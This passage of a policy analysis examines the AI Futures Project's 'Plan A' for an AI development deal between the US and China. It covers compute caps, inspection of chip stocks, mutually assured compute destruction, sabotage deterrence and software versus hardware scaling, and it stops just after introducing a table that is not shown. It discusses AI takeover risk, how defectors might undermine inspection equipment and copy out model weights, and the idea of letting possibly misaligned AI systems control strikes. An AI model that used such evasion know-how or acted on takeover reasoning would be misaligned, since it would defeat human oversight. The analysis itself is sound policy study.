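The most ambitious option is to cap the existential risk each company poses, for example at 1% a month, with several independent assessors estimating the risk for the coming period. In the AI Futures Project's example, a full-speed intelligence explosion has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. For comparison, US aviation rules allow at most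 a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A risk ceiling would reward companies for using safer but less efficient methods, and for withdrawing a model that misbehaves. However, the ceiling depends on the assessors' judgement. Companies would try to influence that judgement, and a government could use it to punish a company it disliked. A limit on compute is cruder but harder to abuse in these ways.

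The AI Futures Project would introduce these rules gradually, beginning with the simplest. It is confident that strict pacing should start when AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone, at the time, fell between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start strict pacing immediately, but all support trying a moderate version now. The federal government would enforce the rules with help from protected whistleblowers and outside auditors, who would have roughly the same access as a privileged employee.

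### Making research public

Plan A goes further and requires companies to publish nearly all their training code and algorithms, a policy called "total research transparency". The subtitle of Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* expresses the hope that people could learn what is scary and stop doing it. Publication also weakens the commercial motive for capabilities research, because rivals can copy any new algorithm.

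The drawback is that a secret project can copy it too. A Plan A co-author estimates, for each of three policies, how much AI progress would leak to secret projects in a usable form and how much of the information relevant to safety decisions would reach governments and the public.

| Policy | Progress a secret project could use | Safety information available to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Publish almost all training code and algorithms | 38% | 90% |
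| Let isolated auditors publish redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Let isolated auditors publish almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

In these estimates, half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. Compute is easier to guard, so full publication doesn't give secret projects everything they need. This is also part of the case for letting compute grow, because governments that want more capable AI without helping secret projects have to get it mainly from chips.

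The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend total transparency for the United States alone, because Chinese companies could use the published algorithms without publishing their own. Its domestic proposal covers only safety research.

### Thresholds instead of quotas

The Institute for Progress would not impose any division of compute yet. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, to write guidelines that define when automated research has become too risky. A threshold might be a certain rate of improvement in AI capabilities, or a series of incidents in which misaligned AI causes a specified amount of harm. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would consider moving compute and researchers towards customer services, safety research and defences against AI misuse. The guidelines would describe how to do this while keeping the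 companies commercially viable.

The Institute doesn't think the current level of automation justifies such a step. It also doesn't ask the government or companies to commit to the guidelines, so nobody would enforce them for now. It asks companies to reveal voluntarily how they divide their compute, but opposes requiring this by law. Legal duties would cover how companies manage risks, what behaviour they train their models to follow, and serious incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require companies to report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Institute also wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

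This approach imposes little burden if the explosion never comes, but it may be too slow if it does. Officials would have to notice that a company had crossed a threshold, agree that it mattered and find the authority to act, perhaps within weeks. The same report also recommends more electricity and data centres for the United States to extend its lead over China. The reserve of compute would therefore grow under the report's version of pacing, and the report proposes no limit on it.

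### Whether US law allows it

The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to pace frontier development. A reader replies in the comments that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or caps on capability. The government would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act, and the reader considers each a weak legal basis for such a requirement.

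According to the reader, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the emergency powers act does not authorise peacetime tariffs, and counted it against the government that no earlier president had used the act that way. The allocation power in the Defense Production Act exists to make factories produce more for national defence, so using it to limit what data centres do would be just as novel. Even if a court accepted this use, writing the rule would routinely take 12 to 24 months, and a judge could suspend it while companies sued. The reader expects a new law and its rules to take four to six years.

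Other readers answered that the executive branch already stops companies from releasing models it considers a security risk, without a specific law. They also said that Congress passed emergency bills within days after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and during the COVID pandemic. One pointed to existing powers, such as securities law and state AI laws, though these mostly require disclosure. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, and suggests that state regulation or agreements between companies might be enough for others.

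The replies show that a determined government could act quickly, but none cites a statute that clearly authorises compute quotas. The closest precedent, given by the Institute for Progress, is from January 2024, when the US government used the Defense Production Act to collect information from frontier AI developers. The government never finalised a rule to make that reporting permanent, and demanding information is a much smaller step than telling companies how to use their chips. An improvised order might last through the first weeks of an emergency, but China would have little reason to rely on a rule that an American judge could suspend.

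Another reader notes that METR's access to Anthropic is voluntary, so a company could withdraw such access when an audit began to threaten its training plans. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right of access. Several readers conclude that Congress needs to act, and the most practical suggestion is to draft a bill now so that it is ready when an incident creates the political will.

### Why a larger stock is harder to check

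An international agreement needs stronger evidence of compliance than a domestic rule, since neither government can take the other's companies to court. Inspectors have to check that declared data centres do only permitted work and that nobody is using undeclared chips.

The Institute for Progress describes several tools for checking declared sites. Meters could record how much power a data centre draws, which differs between training and inference. Secure features on chips could report what the chips run. Inspectors could repeat a small sample of the computations and compare the results with what the owner declared. A trusted AI could examine confidential records, report only whether the owner had kept the rules, and then have its memory wiped. Intelligence agencies would use satellite images and records of chip sales to look for undeclared sites.

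None of these methods for checking declared work is mature, and even by optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. The Institute expects that, without better technology, a reliable agreement would require large-scale inspections or closing data centres. The AI Futures Project likewise thinks an agreement made without preparation might force each country to shut down most of its AI chips for a time. In Plan A, the governments avoid this by modifying data centres so that they can only run finished models.

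The task becomes more demanding as compute grows. Suppose that a secret project becomes dangerous when it has 1% of the world's original stock. To rule it out, inspectors must account for this share of all compute:

required share = 1 − 0.01 / g

g is the factor by which the stock has grown. The table starts from the rough estimate of 470 million H100-equivalents at the beginning of 2030. In every row, the inspectors can overlook at most 4.7 million.

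| Growth since 2030 | World stock, in H100-equivalents | Share inspectors must account for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 470 million | 99% |
| 10x | 4.7 billion | 99.9% |
| 100x | 47 billion | 99.99% |
| 10,000x | 4.7 trillion | 99.9999% |

The number of chips missing at the start doesn't grow, and new chips come from a few factories under joint control, so inspectors don't need to search the world again each year. But they must track new chips almost perfectly. If they lost only 0.1% of the chips added during a hundredfold expansion, the missing chips would amount to almost 10% of the original stock, about ten times what a dangerous project would need. After that expansion, misusing one ten-thousandth of the compute inside licensed data centres would also be enough for such a project.

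Better algorithms make the target stricter still. If published research let a secret project do ten times as much with each chip, a tenth as many chips would be dangerous. After hundredfold growth in the stock, inspectors would then have to account for 99.999% of it. But the Plan A team expects reliable lie detection and AI auditors to make checking much easier during the 2030s, and more compute may bring them sooner. Plan A therefore depends on inspection improving faster than the stock grows.

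Even the first row of the table would be hard to achieve. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 1.5% missing. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025 despite export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 3% of all the AI compute sold by then, more than the 1.5%. The comparison is imperfect, because smugglers hid those chips from American officials and not from the Chinese government, which would have to help with the search under Plan A. But it suggests that tracing 98.5% would take far better records than exist today.

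### Estimates for secret projects

The Plan A team's median estimate is that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's AI compute, and one co-author thinks an American project could divert a similar share. A commenter under the AI Futures Project's suggestions for further work quotes an 80% range of 0.1% to 1.4%, assuming the diversion begins a year before the deal and the United States gets no unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, without accounting for the chance that inspectors find the project later.

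A secret project of this kind would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading laboratories had before the deal. If a tenfold cut in compute makes progress six times slower, a thirtyfold cut makes it about 14 times slower. Work that would have taken a leading laboratory one year would take the project until about 2044 if it started in 2030. But with the most favourable ratio in the AI Futures Project's range, the project would need a little over six years and could finish well before 2040. Algorithms published in the meantime could speed it up.

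In the team's model, such a project has about a 10% chance of reaching "top-expert-dominating AI", which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, undetected before 2040. A co-author estimates about a 20% risk that a secret project overtakes the deal.

These estimates measure different things. The 10% comes from a model of one kind of project, which must reach a particular level by a particular date without anyone finding it. The 20% is one person's overall judgement, and it also covers projects that are only on course to overtake the deal and so force the other parties to respond. That could happen even if inspections work, because a government that discovers a secret project close to success might abandon the agreement and race.

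The 10% also appears to assume that somebody starts such a project, whereas the 20% is for Plan A as a whole. Since the same co-author thinks neither country may be likely to attempt a large one, his higher figure implies considerable doubt about the model or how governments would react. The AI Futures Project says that its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that its analysis is very uncertain.

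The AI Futures Project concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile in this scenario, because the chance of success is below 10%. A reader objects that China would benefit even if its secret project failed, because the deal would still have slowed the United States. China would get that same benefit by keeping the deal, so a secret project would add only its small chance of success, along with a risk of destroying an agreement that China wanted.

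If inspectors report a suspicious data centre, the two governments still have to agree on what it means and what to do about it. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complains that it has plenty of detail on making compute visible to governments but no decision procedures.

### When the rules lapse

Good inspection can keep compute away from capabilities research only while the law or agreement behind it lasts. The co-author who puts the risk from secret projects at 20% sees a larger danger in the deal itself breaking down or degrading, which they put at 50%. Once the rules stopped applying, a company that had used 5% of its compute for capabilities research could use up to 20 times as much, though moving its chips would take time. By Davidson's ratio, its research would go about eight times faster even if the world had built no new chips since the rules began.

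Plan A therefore adds mutually assured compute destruction to its rules on how compute is used. The AI Futures Project considers such a mechanism less important for domestic pacing, which it expects to last only about a year because China would catch up by then. At recent growth rates, compute would double or triple in that year, whereas under Plan A it could grow a hundredfold in three years.

However, the domestic proposal relies on the United States being able to speed up again if China comes close to dominance. American companies would then move compute from serving customers and safety work back to capabilities research while racing China.

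## Destroying or disabling the compute if the agreement collapses

Plan A's safeguard against a breakdown is mutually assured compute destruction, or MACD. Either government could destroy the data centres that the two countries have built since the deal began. If they then went back to racing, they would have roughly the compute they had in 2030.

In August 2026, Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Plan A could go ahead without MACD but would be riskier. In his example, each country suspects the other of racing after a conflict over Taiwan a few years into the deal. He guesses that a hundredfold increase in compute would make the race ten times faster, while the ratio Davidson uses gives 25 times. He thinks frightened governments might then fire missiles at each other's data centres, which could start a world war. MACD would give them a less violent way to get rid of the compute.

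### How the arrangement would work

Under Plan A, the United States puts almost all its data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China puts its own in Canada, on the American border. Each country's chips run only while they keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. Kokotajlo also describes kill switches that would let either government destroy the new data centres.

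Suppose China discovers that the United States has broken the deal. China stops sending the messages, so the American chips shut down, and it destroys the data centres that house them. The United States does the same to the Chinese data centres in Canada. Each country then falls back on its cold storage, which the other side doesn't threaten.

The data centres' location is a backup in case someone has sabotaged the switches. The United States couldn't defend sites in Mongolia against the Chinese army, so it would wreck its own machines rather than let China have them. China would do the same to its machines in Canada. One Plan A co-author expects this to require no bombs. If the data centres were further from the rival's territory, the co-author thinks the two countries might fight over them, or one might keep its own. Both might also decide that an attack wasn't worth it and leave the compute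 in place.

All this depends on owners destroying their machines in time. The "continue" messages wouldn't stop China from using American chips it captured intact, because China sends those messages. Under the shares planned for 2040, capturing those chips would give China another 35% of the world's compute.

The host countries would also have to agree. Zvi quotes a sceptic who can't see Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres there, especially if China chose Canada because it is a soft target for the United States. Zvi doesn't think this is especially hard to solve if the economics work out. Friedman objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign countries.

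### The balance of compute after a breakdown

MACD would change both the world's total compute and each country's share of it. The table combines the shares from a footnote to the Forethought post with rough amounts in H100-equivalents. The amounts assume a world stock of 470 million at the start of 2030, growth to 10,000 times that by 2040, and cold storage equal to the 2030 stock.

| | Share in 2040 | Amount in 2040 | Share of cold storage | Amount in cold storage |
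|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 1.6 trillion | 80% | 376 million |
| China | 20% | 940 billion | 8% | 38 million |
| Other countries | 45% | 2.1 trillion | 12% | 56 million |

China has a little over half as much compute as the United States before the breakdown, and a tenth as much afterwards. With the 2040 shares, Davidson's ratio implies that an intelligence explosion would take China about one and a half times as long as the United States. With cold storage, it would take China five times as long.

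The two countries' threats are therefore unequal. The United States can respond to Chinese cheating by destroying the new data centres, which would restore its tenfold lead in compute at a huge economic cost. China would pay a similar cost if it responded to American cheating in the same way, but it would end up with a smaller share of compute than before. Because China has more to lose from a breakdown, it has a reason to keep the deal but less reason to punish an American violation.

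A larger Chinese share of cold storage would make China's threat more believable. To have the same ratio to the United States as in 2040, China would need about 215 million H100-equivalents in cold storage, almost six times what it had before the deal. The United States would probably refuse, because it can tolerate a breakdown only if the old balance returns.

The compute in cold storage is also dry tinder. It is only one ten-thousandth of the 2040 stock, but it equals all the compute the world had in 2030, when Plan A assumes an intelligence explosion was about to begin. MACD would slow the race to roughly its 2030 speed without preventing it, and algorithms published since 2030 could make the race faster than that.

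A country could also misuse chips in cold storage while the deal was in force. If 1% of the 2030 stock is enough for a dangerous secret project, cold storage contains enough for a hundred such projects, so inspectors would have to watch it too. Keeping the chips in warehouses without power would make them harder to misuse and delay a race if the deal collapsed.

The Plan A co-author suggests adding large numbers of chips that have safer AI models built in and can't run anything else. These chips could keep some AI services going after a breakdown while contributing less to a race than ordinary chips would. The threat to destroy or disable the ordinary chips would also be more believable, because less would be lost by carrying it out.

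### Detecting a violation within days

Davidson sees three challenges for MACD, and the first is speed of detection. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, the explosion might already be over. In his 2033 scenario, where the explosion takes two weeks, a three-day delay would let a defector get a fifth of the way through it. In his 2040 scenario, the explosion takes 14 hours and would finish long before anyone noticed. But if slow experiments and training runs stretched the explosion to five weeks, detecting it within three days would still be soon enough.

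A defector could gain even from an unfinished intelligence explosion. Just before its rival destroyed its data centres, the defector could copy out its new models' weights and its algorithmic insights, then start the race to rebuild with a decisive lead. Davidson describes how a defector might undermine the inspection equipment, start the explosion in secret and keep copying out the results. It might also prepare to hold its data centres for as long as possible and to destroy the rival's as soon as the rival found out.

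Some of Plan A's other security measures, meant to stop AI systems from escaping, would also make copying harder. According to Astral Codex Ten, the data centres' outside connections would be so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search everyone entering or leaving for storage devices. But a government that owned the data centre might overpower the guards in the last hours, and a description of a new algorithm is short enough to send over a very slow connection.

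Davidson, who says he isn't an expert on verification, thinks reliable detection would be very difficult against a determined opponent. The defector could tamper with the equipment, or use millions of expert-level AIs to search for weaknesses in it. He proposes guardrails on AI systems everywhere to stop them from doing such work, but admits this is tricky because the people who strengthen the equipment also have to study its weaknesses.

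Even honest inspectors might disagree about what they had found. A critic of the AI Futures Project points out that radar stations can detect nuclear missiles in flight, and that the United States and Russia each know the other would see a launch. The critic compares detecting an AI takeoff to asking a panel of quarrelsome experts whether missiles might have been launched. A government that had to destroy much of its own economy on such evidence would probably want to wait for more.

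### Destroying the compute in time

A country that detected a violation would still have to stop the other side's chips, and Davidson thinks a delay of days could again be fatal. The defector might have secretly disabled the shutdown mechanisms on its chips. It might also disrupt the rival's military operations and drop troops by air to defend its own data centres.

Withholding the "continue" messages would be the fastest method, since China could stop American chips that still needed them without sending troops. The delay would depend on how long each message stayed valid. If each lasted a week, the chips could run for up to a week after China stopped sending them, but if each lasted only an hour, a broken cable could shut down much of the American economy. Withholding messages would not stop chips that no longer needed them, so China would still have to be ready to attack the sites.

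Davidson suggests making such an attack easier by banning the United States from any military presence near its data centres or anywhere near Mongolia, with similar rules for other countries. China has no bases near Canada to give up, but the United States might have to give up bases in South Korea and Japan if "near" were defined broadly.

Friedman argues that deliberately making data centres vulnerable could worsen a crisis by tempting a country to strike first, seize or sabotage a rival's sites, or destroy them on a false alarm. Nuclear powers keep some weapons where they can survive an attack, so a government that receives an uncertain warning can wait. But a government that expects to lose its data centres soon has a reason to start an intelligence explosion before that happens.

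The Plan A co-author expects the vulnerability of data centres to reduce the danger, because nobody gains from seizing a data centre that its owner will destroy first. This is a good answer to the fear of seizure if the destruction is reliable, but a weaker one to the fear that an owner might destroy its own machines over a false alarm.

### More than two powers

MACD gets harder once another power can run a fast intelligence explosion. Davidson's example is a Europe that has caught up with the frontier. Some European data centres would presumably be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's compute by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also work together to run an intelligence explosion that the United States couldn't stop.

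Suppose Europe had 20% of the world's compute in 2040 and put half of it near China. The United States could destroy the other half, along with all the Chinese data centres in Canada. But China and Europe would still have 10% of the 2040 total, a thousand times what the whole world had in 2030.

The powers could require every chip to receive messages from all of them to keep running. Each power would then have a veto over everyone's compute, but any one government could also halt the world economy, and each new member would raise the risk of an accident. The location of the data centres would no longer provide a backup, since a site can't be vulnerable to every power at once. Plan A's broad spread of AI makes this problem more likely.

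### Choosing to carry out the threat

Davidson worries most that governments able to carry out MACD would choose not to. The name comes from mutually assured destruction, the idea that the United States and Russia don't attack each other with nuclear weapons because each expects the other to strike back. Plan A depends on China destroying American data centres if the United States violates the agreement. But the same fear of retaliation would keep China from doing so, because the United States would then destroy China's data centres.

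The timing also differs from nuclear deterrence, where a country retaliates after it has been attacked. When China learns that the United States has cheated, its own data centres are still running, and it will probably lose them only if it destroys the American ones. Its alternative is to leave both in place and race. Losing its data centres would immediately harm China's citizens and companies, and destroying the American ones wouldn't let China catch up if the United States had already pulled ahead and copied its work elsewhere.

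A small calculation shows how afraid of AI China would have to be. Suppose it values winning the race at 10 points, losing to the United States at 4 and an AI takeover at 0. Because the United States has a head start, China has a 20% chance of winning a fast race. Destroying the data centres lowers this to 10%, since China has less in cold storage, but the slower race has only a 10% risk of takeover. Let r be the risk of takeover in the fast race and c the economic cost of destruction in points. China's average payoffs are:

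racing = (1 − r)(0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4) = 5.2(1 − r)

destroying = 0.9(0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4) − c = 4.14 − c

The numbers are invented, but they show how the decision depends on the cost.

| Economic cost of destruction | China should destroy the data centres if it puts the takeover risk above |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 20% |
| 1 point | 40% |
| 2 points | 59% |
| 3 points | 78% |

Giving China a larger share of cold storage would help here. If that raised its chance of winning the slower race from 10% to 30%, the threshold for a 2-point loss would fall from 59% to 38%.

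If China's leaders shared Kokotajlo's view of the risk, China would be above the thresholds for a loss of 0 or 1 points, though not necessarily above the two higher ones. In the podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, he said that under current conditions AI systems are more likely than not to turn on the people who built them, whereas a country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident. Leaders who agreed might destroy the data centres to save themselves, even if doing so hurt their position in the race.

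MACD therefore works only if both governments keep believing that a fast explosion is unacceptably dangerous. Davidson expects this belief to be fragile, because presidents change and public support for a pause may fade. Years of safe and profitable AI could also persuade leaders that the danger had passed. An unsure government might debate for a few days and lose its chance to act.

A government might also use MACD for reasons unrelated to a violation. The AI Futures Project's critic suggests that China could destroy everyone's compute if its economy depended less on compute than America's did. The United States could have a similar motive under the cold storage shares, because a breakdown would restore its tenfold lead. The critic adds that China might fear an unstable American president setting off the destruction for no good reason. Before signing, each government would have to weigh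 this concrete danger against an AI takeover that might never happen.

Both governments would want ways to settle disputes before they reached that point. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators approve, but American regulators want a ban. The two presidents bargain and threaten until Xi accepts a ban in both countries. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A reply from the Plan A side says that the team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal, but considers even this loose arrangement a significant improvement on the present.

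Regular contact between officials could prevent some of these crises. Kokotajlo expects hundreds of American and Chinese officials to talk constantly, as American and Soviet officials did during the Second World War, even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. China might also be able to withhold the "continue" messages for a day while the two sides investigated, then switch the chips back on. Even a day without AI would be expensive by the mid-2030s, but a government would probably find a temporary shutdown easier to order than permanent destruction.

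### Chip factories and robots

Destroying the data centres wouldn't be enough if the chip factories survived. At the growth rate Davidson uses for 2033, the world's chip factories would need a little over two days to make as much compute as the world had in 2030. A country with 35% of those factories would need about a week. It would still have to install the chips, but a kill switch that ruined only chips would leave the buildings and power supplies ready for new ones.

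Plan A therefore puts the fabs, and the robots that could rebuild them, in special economic zones that the other side can easily destroy. Davidson concludes that carrying out MACD would mean destroying most of the physical economy, and thinks neither government currently seems likely to do this.

He supports this with the example of Nvidia, which successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips. The pressure against destroying most of the economy would be orders of magnitude greater. The calculation above also supports his point, since each extra point of economic cost raises the takeover risk that would justify destruction by about 19 percentage points.

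A government could spare the robots and fabs at first and destroy them only if the other side began to rebuild. That would reduce the immediate losses, but the government would have to make another decision within days, and the defector would have had time to prepare its defences. In the AI Futures Project's suggestions for further work, Thomas Larsen acknowledges Davidson's criticism and proposes exploring a version of Plan A that limits compute instead, which would leave much less to destroy.

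### Leaving the decision to machines

Because governments might hesitate to act, Davidson suggests they could hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems as the compute builds up. These systems would bomb the data centres when they detected a violation, without waiting for human approval. A potential defector could then no longer hope that the other side's leaders would hesitate.

The most obvious danger is a false alarm. Suppose each of the two countries has a system that checks for violations once a day and destroys the other side's data centres if it detects one. If each system raises a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks, the chance of at least one mistaken attack over ten years is about 52%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require each system to raise no more than one false alarm in about 730,000 checks. Engineers couldn't easily prove that a system was this reliable, because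 they would have few real violations to test it on and a clever defector would try to hide its violations.

A defector would want to hack the system to keep it from detecting the defection, while someone who wanted to cripple both economies would want to hack it to set it off. The AI running the system would control weapons and might also be misaligned.

Plan A's schedule makes this last danger worse. In Astral Codex Ten's account, people give AI control over things like nuclear missiles only around 2040, once they are very certain that the AI is fully aligned. But if compute grows a hundredfold by 2033, governments would need automatic destruction years earlier, when they would have less reason to trust the AI.

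A system that only withheld "continue" messages would be safer, because its mistakes would interrupt work without destroying anything, and people could correct them within hours. It would be less effective against a defector that had disabled the shutdown mechanism, so governments would still have to decide for themselves whether to bomb.

### Sabotage without a treaty

MACD resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed earlier in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, summarises their argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to develop superintelligence alone, and so will stop it by force. They could launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or physically attack the compute and power supplies it needs for training.

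Hendrycks and his co-authors think this could deter each side from racing, but that it would take care to keep stable. They recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and make them more transparent. Zvi calls MACD a version of MAIM.

MAIM requires no treaty, so it could work before a deal or after one failed. It also makes the decision to act somewhat easier, because a country that secretly ruined a rival's training run wouldn't have to give up its own compute, though the rival might retaliate. And because sabotage can be limited to one project, a government might use it on weaker evidence than it would need before wrecking both economies.

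But without a treaty, a country has no inspectors in its rival's data centres and has to rely on spies, satellites and intercepted messages. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that the difficulty of observing a rival's AI projects weakens the comparison with nuclear deterrence. This difficulty would be especially serious if there were a lot of dry tinder, because a government might have only two weeks to discover and sabotage a project.

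MAIM also leaves most of the compute in place. A cyberattack might delay one training run, but the rival could move the work to another site, so the attacker would have to keep finding and disrupting new projects. Missiles would do more lasting damage, but the data centres would probably be on the rival's own territory, and an attack there could start the war that MACD is supposed to prevent. If Plan A collapsed and neither side used the kill switches, such attacks would be one of the few remaining ways to slow the race.

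### Whether Plan A would strengthen China

Davidson also worries about who would win after a breakdown. MACD would take away most of China's gain in compute, but China would keep the published algorithms and most likely the latest chip technology. Davidson thinks China could plausibly still become dominant because of its industrial advantage over the United States.

The AI Futures Project's critic points out that China already leads in electricity, power plants, transformers, batteries, industrial robots and humanoid robots, all of which would help it rebuild data centres and fabs.

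Rebuilding takes time, however. Suppose both countries started with the compute they had in cold storage, and each year China multiplied its compute by five and the United States by two and a half. China would need more than three years to close the United States' tenfold lead. If the United States could complete an intelligence explosion in about a year with its stored compute, it would finish first. China's industry would matter more if AI progress were slower, or if the United States spent several years making its systems safe.

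The balance before the deal also matters because it determines each side's share of the compute in cold storage. The critic estimates that American models are perhaps eight months ahead in quality, but is unsure whether that lead will grow or shrink. If China caught up before signing, it would get a larger share. Its threat to destroy American data centres would then be more believable, but the United States would have a smaller lead to fall back on.

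Davidson would like versions of Plan A that do more to preserve the current balance of AI power. China might have little interest in signing such a version. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would agree to Plan A partly because it is losing the race and the deal would enforce a tie.

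## Building less compute in the first place

Davidson's alternative to Plan A is to ban new compute and new chip factories, then let AI become more capable slowly through better software. In his Forethought post he calls this software scaling, as opposed to Plan A's hardware scaling. Under this approach, governments would have no new data centres to destroy in a crisis.

Under software scaling, the world would still keep its existing chips, perhaps 470 million H100-equivalents if the deal began in 2030, and a defector could turn them to capabilities research. But in the simple model of an intelligence explosion, the pace of progress at each level of software depends on the amount of compute, so a stock that stays the same size can't raise it. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would be shorter in 2040 only because the permitted software work had already made some of the progress.

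### The option-value argument

Davidson isn't sure which kind of scaling is safer, and suspects that the AI Futures Project isn't either. He recommends starting with software because that choice is easier to reverse. Governments will learn whether they can quickly destroy a defector's compute and eliminate secret projects, and whether thieves can use the software they steal. A government that has held hardware back can allow more chips if it finds that it can't trust models that reason in neuralese. But if it has let compute grow and can't detect violations fast enough, it has to get rid of data centres and factories that people depend on.

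Going back to the 2030 stock would mean scrapping 99% of the world's AI compute after three years of Plan A's growth, and 99.99% after ten years.

Davidson concedes that adding compute also takes time. At Plan A's early pace, compute grows tenfold in about 17 months, but that pace relies on robots and AI-run factories that countries would mostly lack if they had limited hardware production. Governments could make later expansion faster by letting existing factories make replacement chips, which would keep engineers and suppliers in business.

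A more serious weakness is that software progress is also hard to reverse. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objects to Plan A's policy of publishing research because nobody can unpublish an algorithm, and argues that governments that are unsure should prefer a plan they can amend later. Software scaling has the same problem if the algorithms leak. Davidson's argument therefore works best if governments can keep new algorithms secret, and they would still have to find out whether they can.

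### What extra compute can pay for

Hardware scaling gives developers enough compute to use safer but less efficient methods. The extra compute such a method needs to reach a given capability is called a safety tax. The main example is readable reasoning, which may require a larger model than neuralese does.

Suppose a developer has ten million H100-equivalents. It could train a neuralese model on one million of them in three months while running nine million AI workers on the rest. A readable model of the same ability needs ten times as much compute, both to train and to run. The table shows how long training would take with the stock fixed at ten million, assuming training speed is proportional to the number of chips used.

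| Share of chips used for training | No safety tax | 10x tax | 100x tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 months | 2.5 years | 25 years |
| 50% | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100% | 9 days | 3 months | 2.5 years |

With a tenfold tax, the developer can finish in three months only by stopping all its other work. The finished model also takes more compute to run, so nine million chips would support only 900,000 AI workers. The developer could instead train on one million chips for three months, but the model would be weaker, no better than a neuralese model trained on 100,000 chips.

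Under Plan A, the developer would have 100 million H100-equivalents after about 17 months if its stock grew as fast as the world's. It could then train the readable model in three months on a tenth of its chips and run nine million AI workers on the rest. The compute requirements of safety measures also multiply when the measures are combined, so two that each need ten times the compute need a hundred times together. Growth under Plan A could supply that in about three years.

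Countries could do more with a fixed stock of compute if they pooled it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about a ninth of the world's running compute, so a single project with all of it could have absorbed a ninefold tax without any new chips. The AI Futures Project lists a "CERN for AI" among the plans that might compete with Plan A. Under this plan, an international project would develop frontier AI, and all other projects would have to stay well behind. But a project that took the whole stock would leave nothing for customers and put a great deal of power in one organisation.

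Better software could also make up for the lower efficiency of readable models. If regulated research doubled their efficiency every year, they would make up a factor of ten in a little over three years.

Davidson replies that people will have to learn to align neuralese models eventually. Under Plan A, very capable readable AI would help with that work, but only late in the process, when a lot of compute had already built up. Under software scaling, less capable readable AI would help earlier, when governments could more easily slow down or stop. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Forethought post asks what besides Plan A would stop anyone from building neuralese models. Software scaling wouldn't, because it includes developing them under supervision. The safety of software scaling depends on whether the less capable AI is good enough to help align them.

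More compute would also let developers run more AI researchers on safety. One Plan A co-author thinks solving alignment might take hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed, which large numbers of fast AI researchers could compress. With a hundred times the compute, a developer could run a hundred times as many of these researchers. If they duplicated each other's work as much as Davidson's exponent implies for capabilities research, safety research would go about 25 times faster. The world would get this benefit while the deal held, and the dry tinder would do harm only if the deal failed.

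One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement expects no such benefit. They think the most promising alignment research needs almost no compute and won't need much for decades, so the less compute there is, the better. Someone who agrees has little reason to accept the extra risk of Plan A's build-up.

Finally, growth gives the public a reason to keep the deal. *Plan A by AI 2040*, the LessWrong review of the scenario, says that a citizen's dividend of $45,000 in 2032 would reduce important political risks. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." Software scaling would give the public less, but it would still help, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips do twice the work. However, growth also makes people less willing to destroy the compute when someone breaks the deal.

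### Keeping algorithms from leaking

Governments can count and guard chips, but a researcher can memorize a new training method and take it elsewhere. Some kinds of software are harder to copy. A secret project could quickly copy a new model architecture, but not a huge library of practice tasks for reinforcement learning or a method that works only on particular hardware.

Davidson suggests three ways to limit leaks but cites no test of any of them against a secret government project. The most familiar is better information security. AI companies already protect their code and model weights, but keeping algorithms from a determined government for ten years would be much harder. Software scaling would also probably mean giving up Plan A's policy of publishing research, and so losing much of the outside scrutiny.

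He also suggests strongly favouring algorithms that work only with a lot of compute. The Plan A team's median estimate is that a secret project would have 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so it couldn't use a technique that needed ten million. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement guesses that about 90% of algorithmic progress already depends on scale. How to encourage such algorithms is still an open question for the AI Futures Project. A hardware freeze makes the method less effective, because it keeps legitimate projects from pulling further ahead of secret ones in compute.

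The third method, designing hardware and software for each other, conflicts with a strict ban on new chips because it requires making specialised ones. Governments could allow these as replacements for old chips. Until enough were in use, legitimate projects would run their software on the same general-purpose chips that a thief could have.

### Caps on chips and factories

A ban on new chip factories would prevent most of the build-up, but existing factories could still add a lot of compute. The table assumes that the stock of compute grows by a factor of 2.2 each year until 2030, that each chip lasts exactly six years, and that existing factories keep making the same number of chips each year as in 2029. The last column uses Davidson's exponent.

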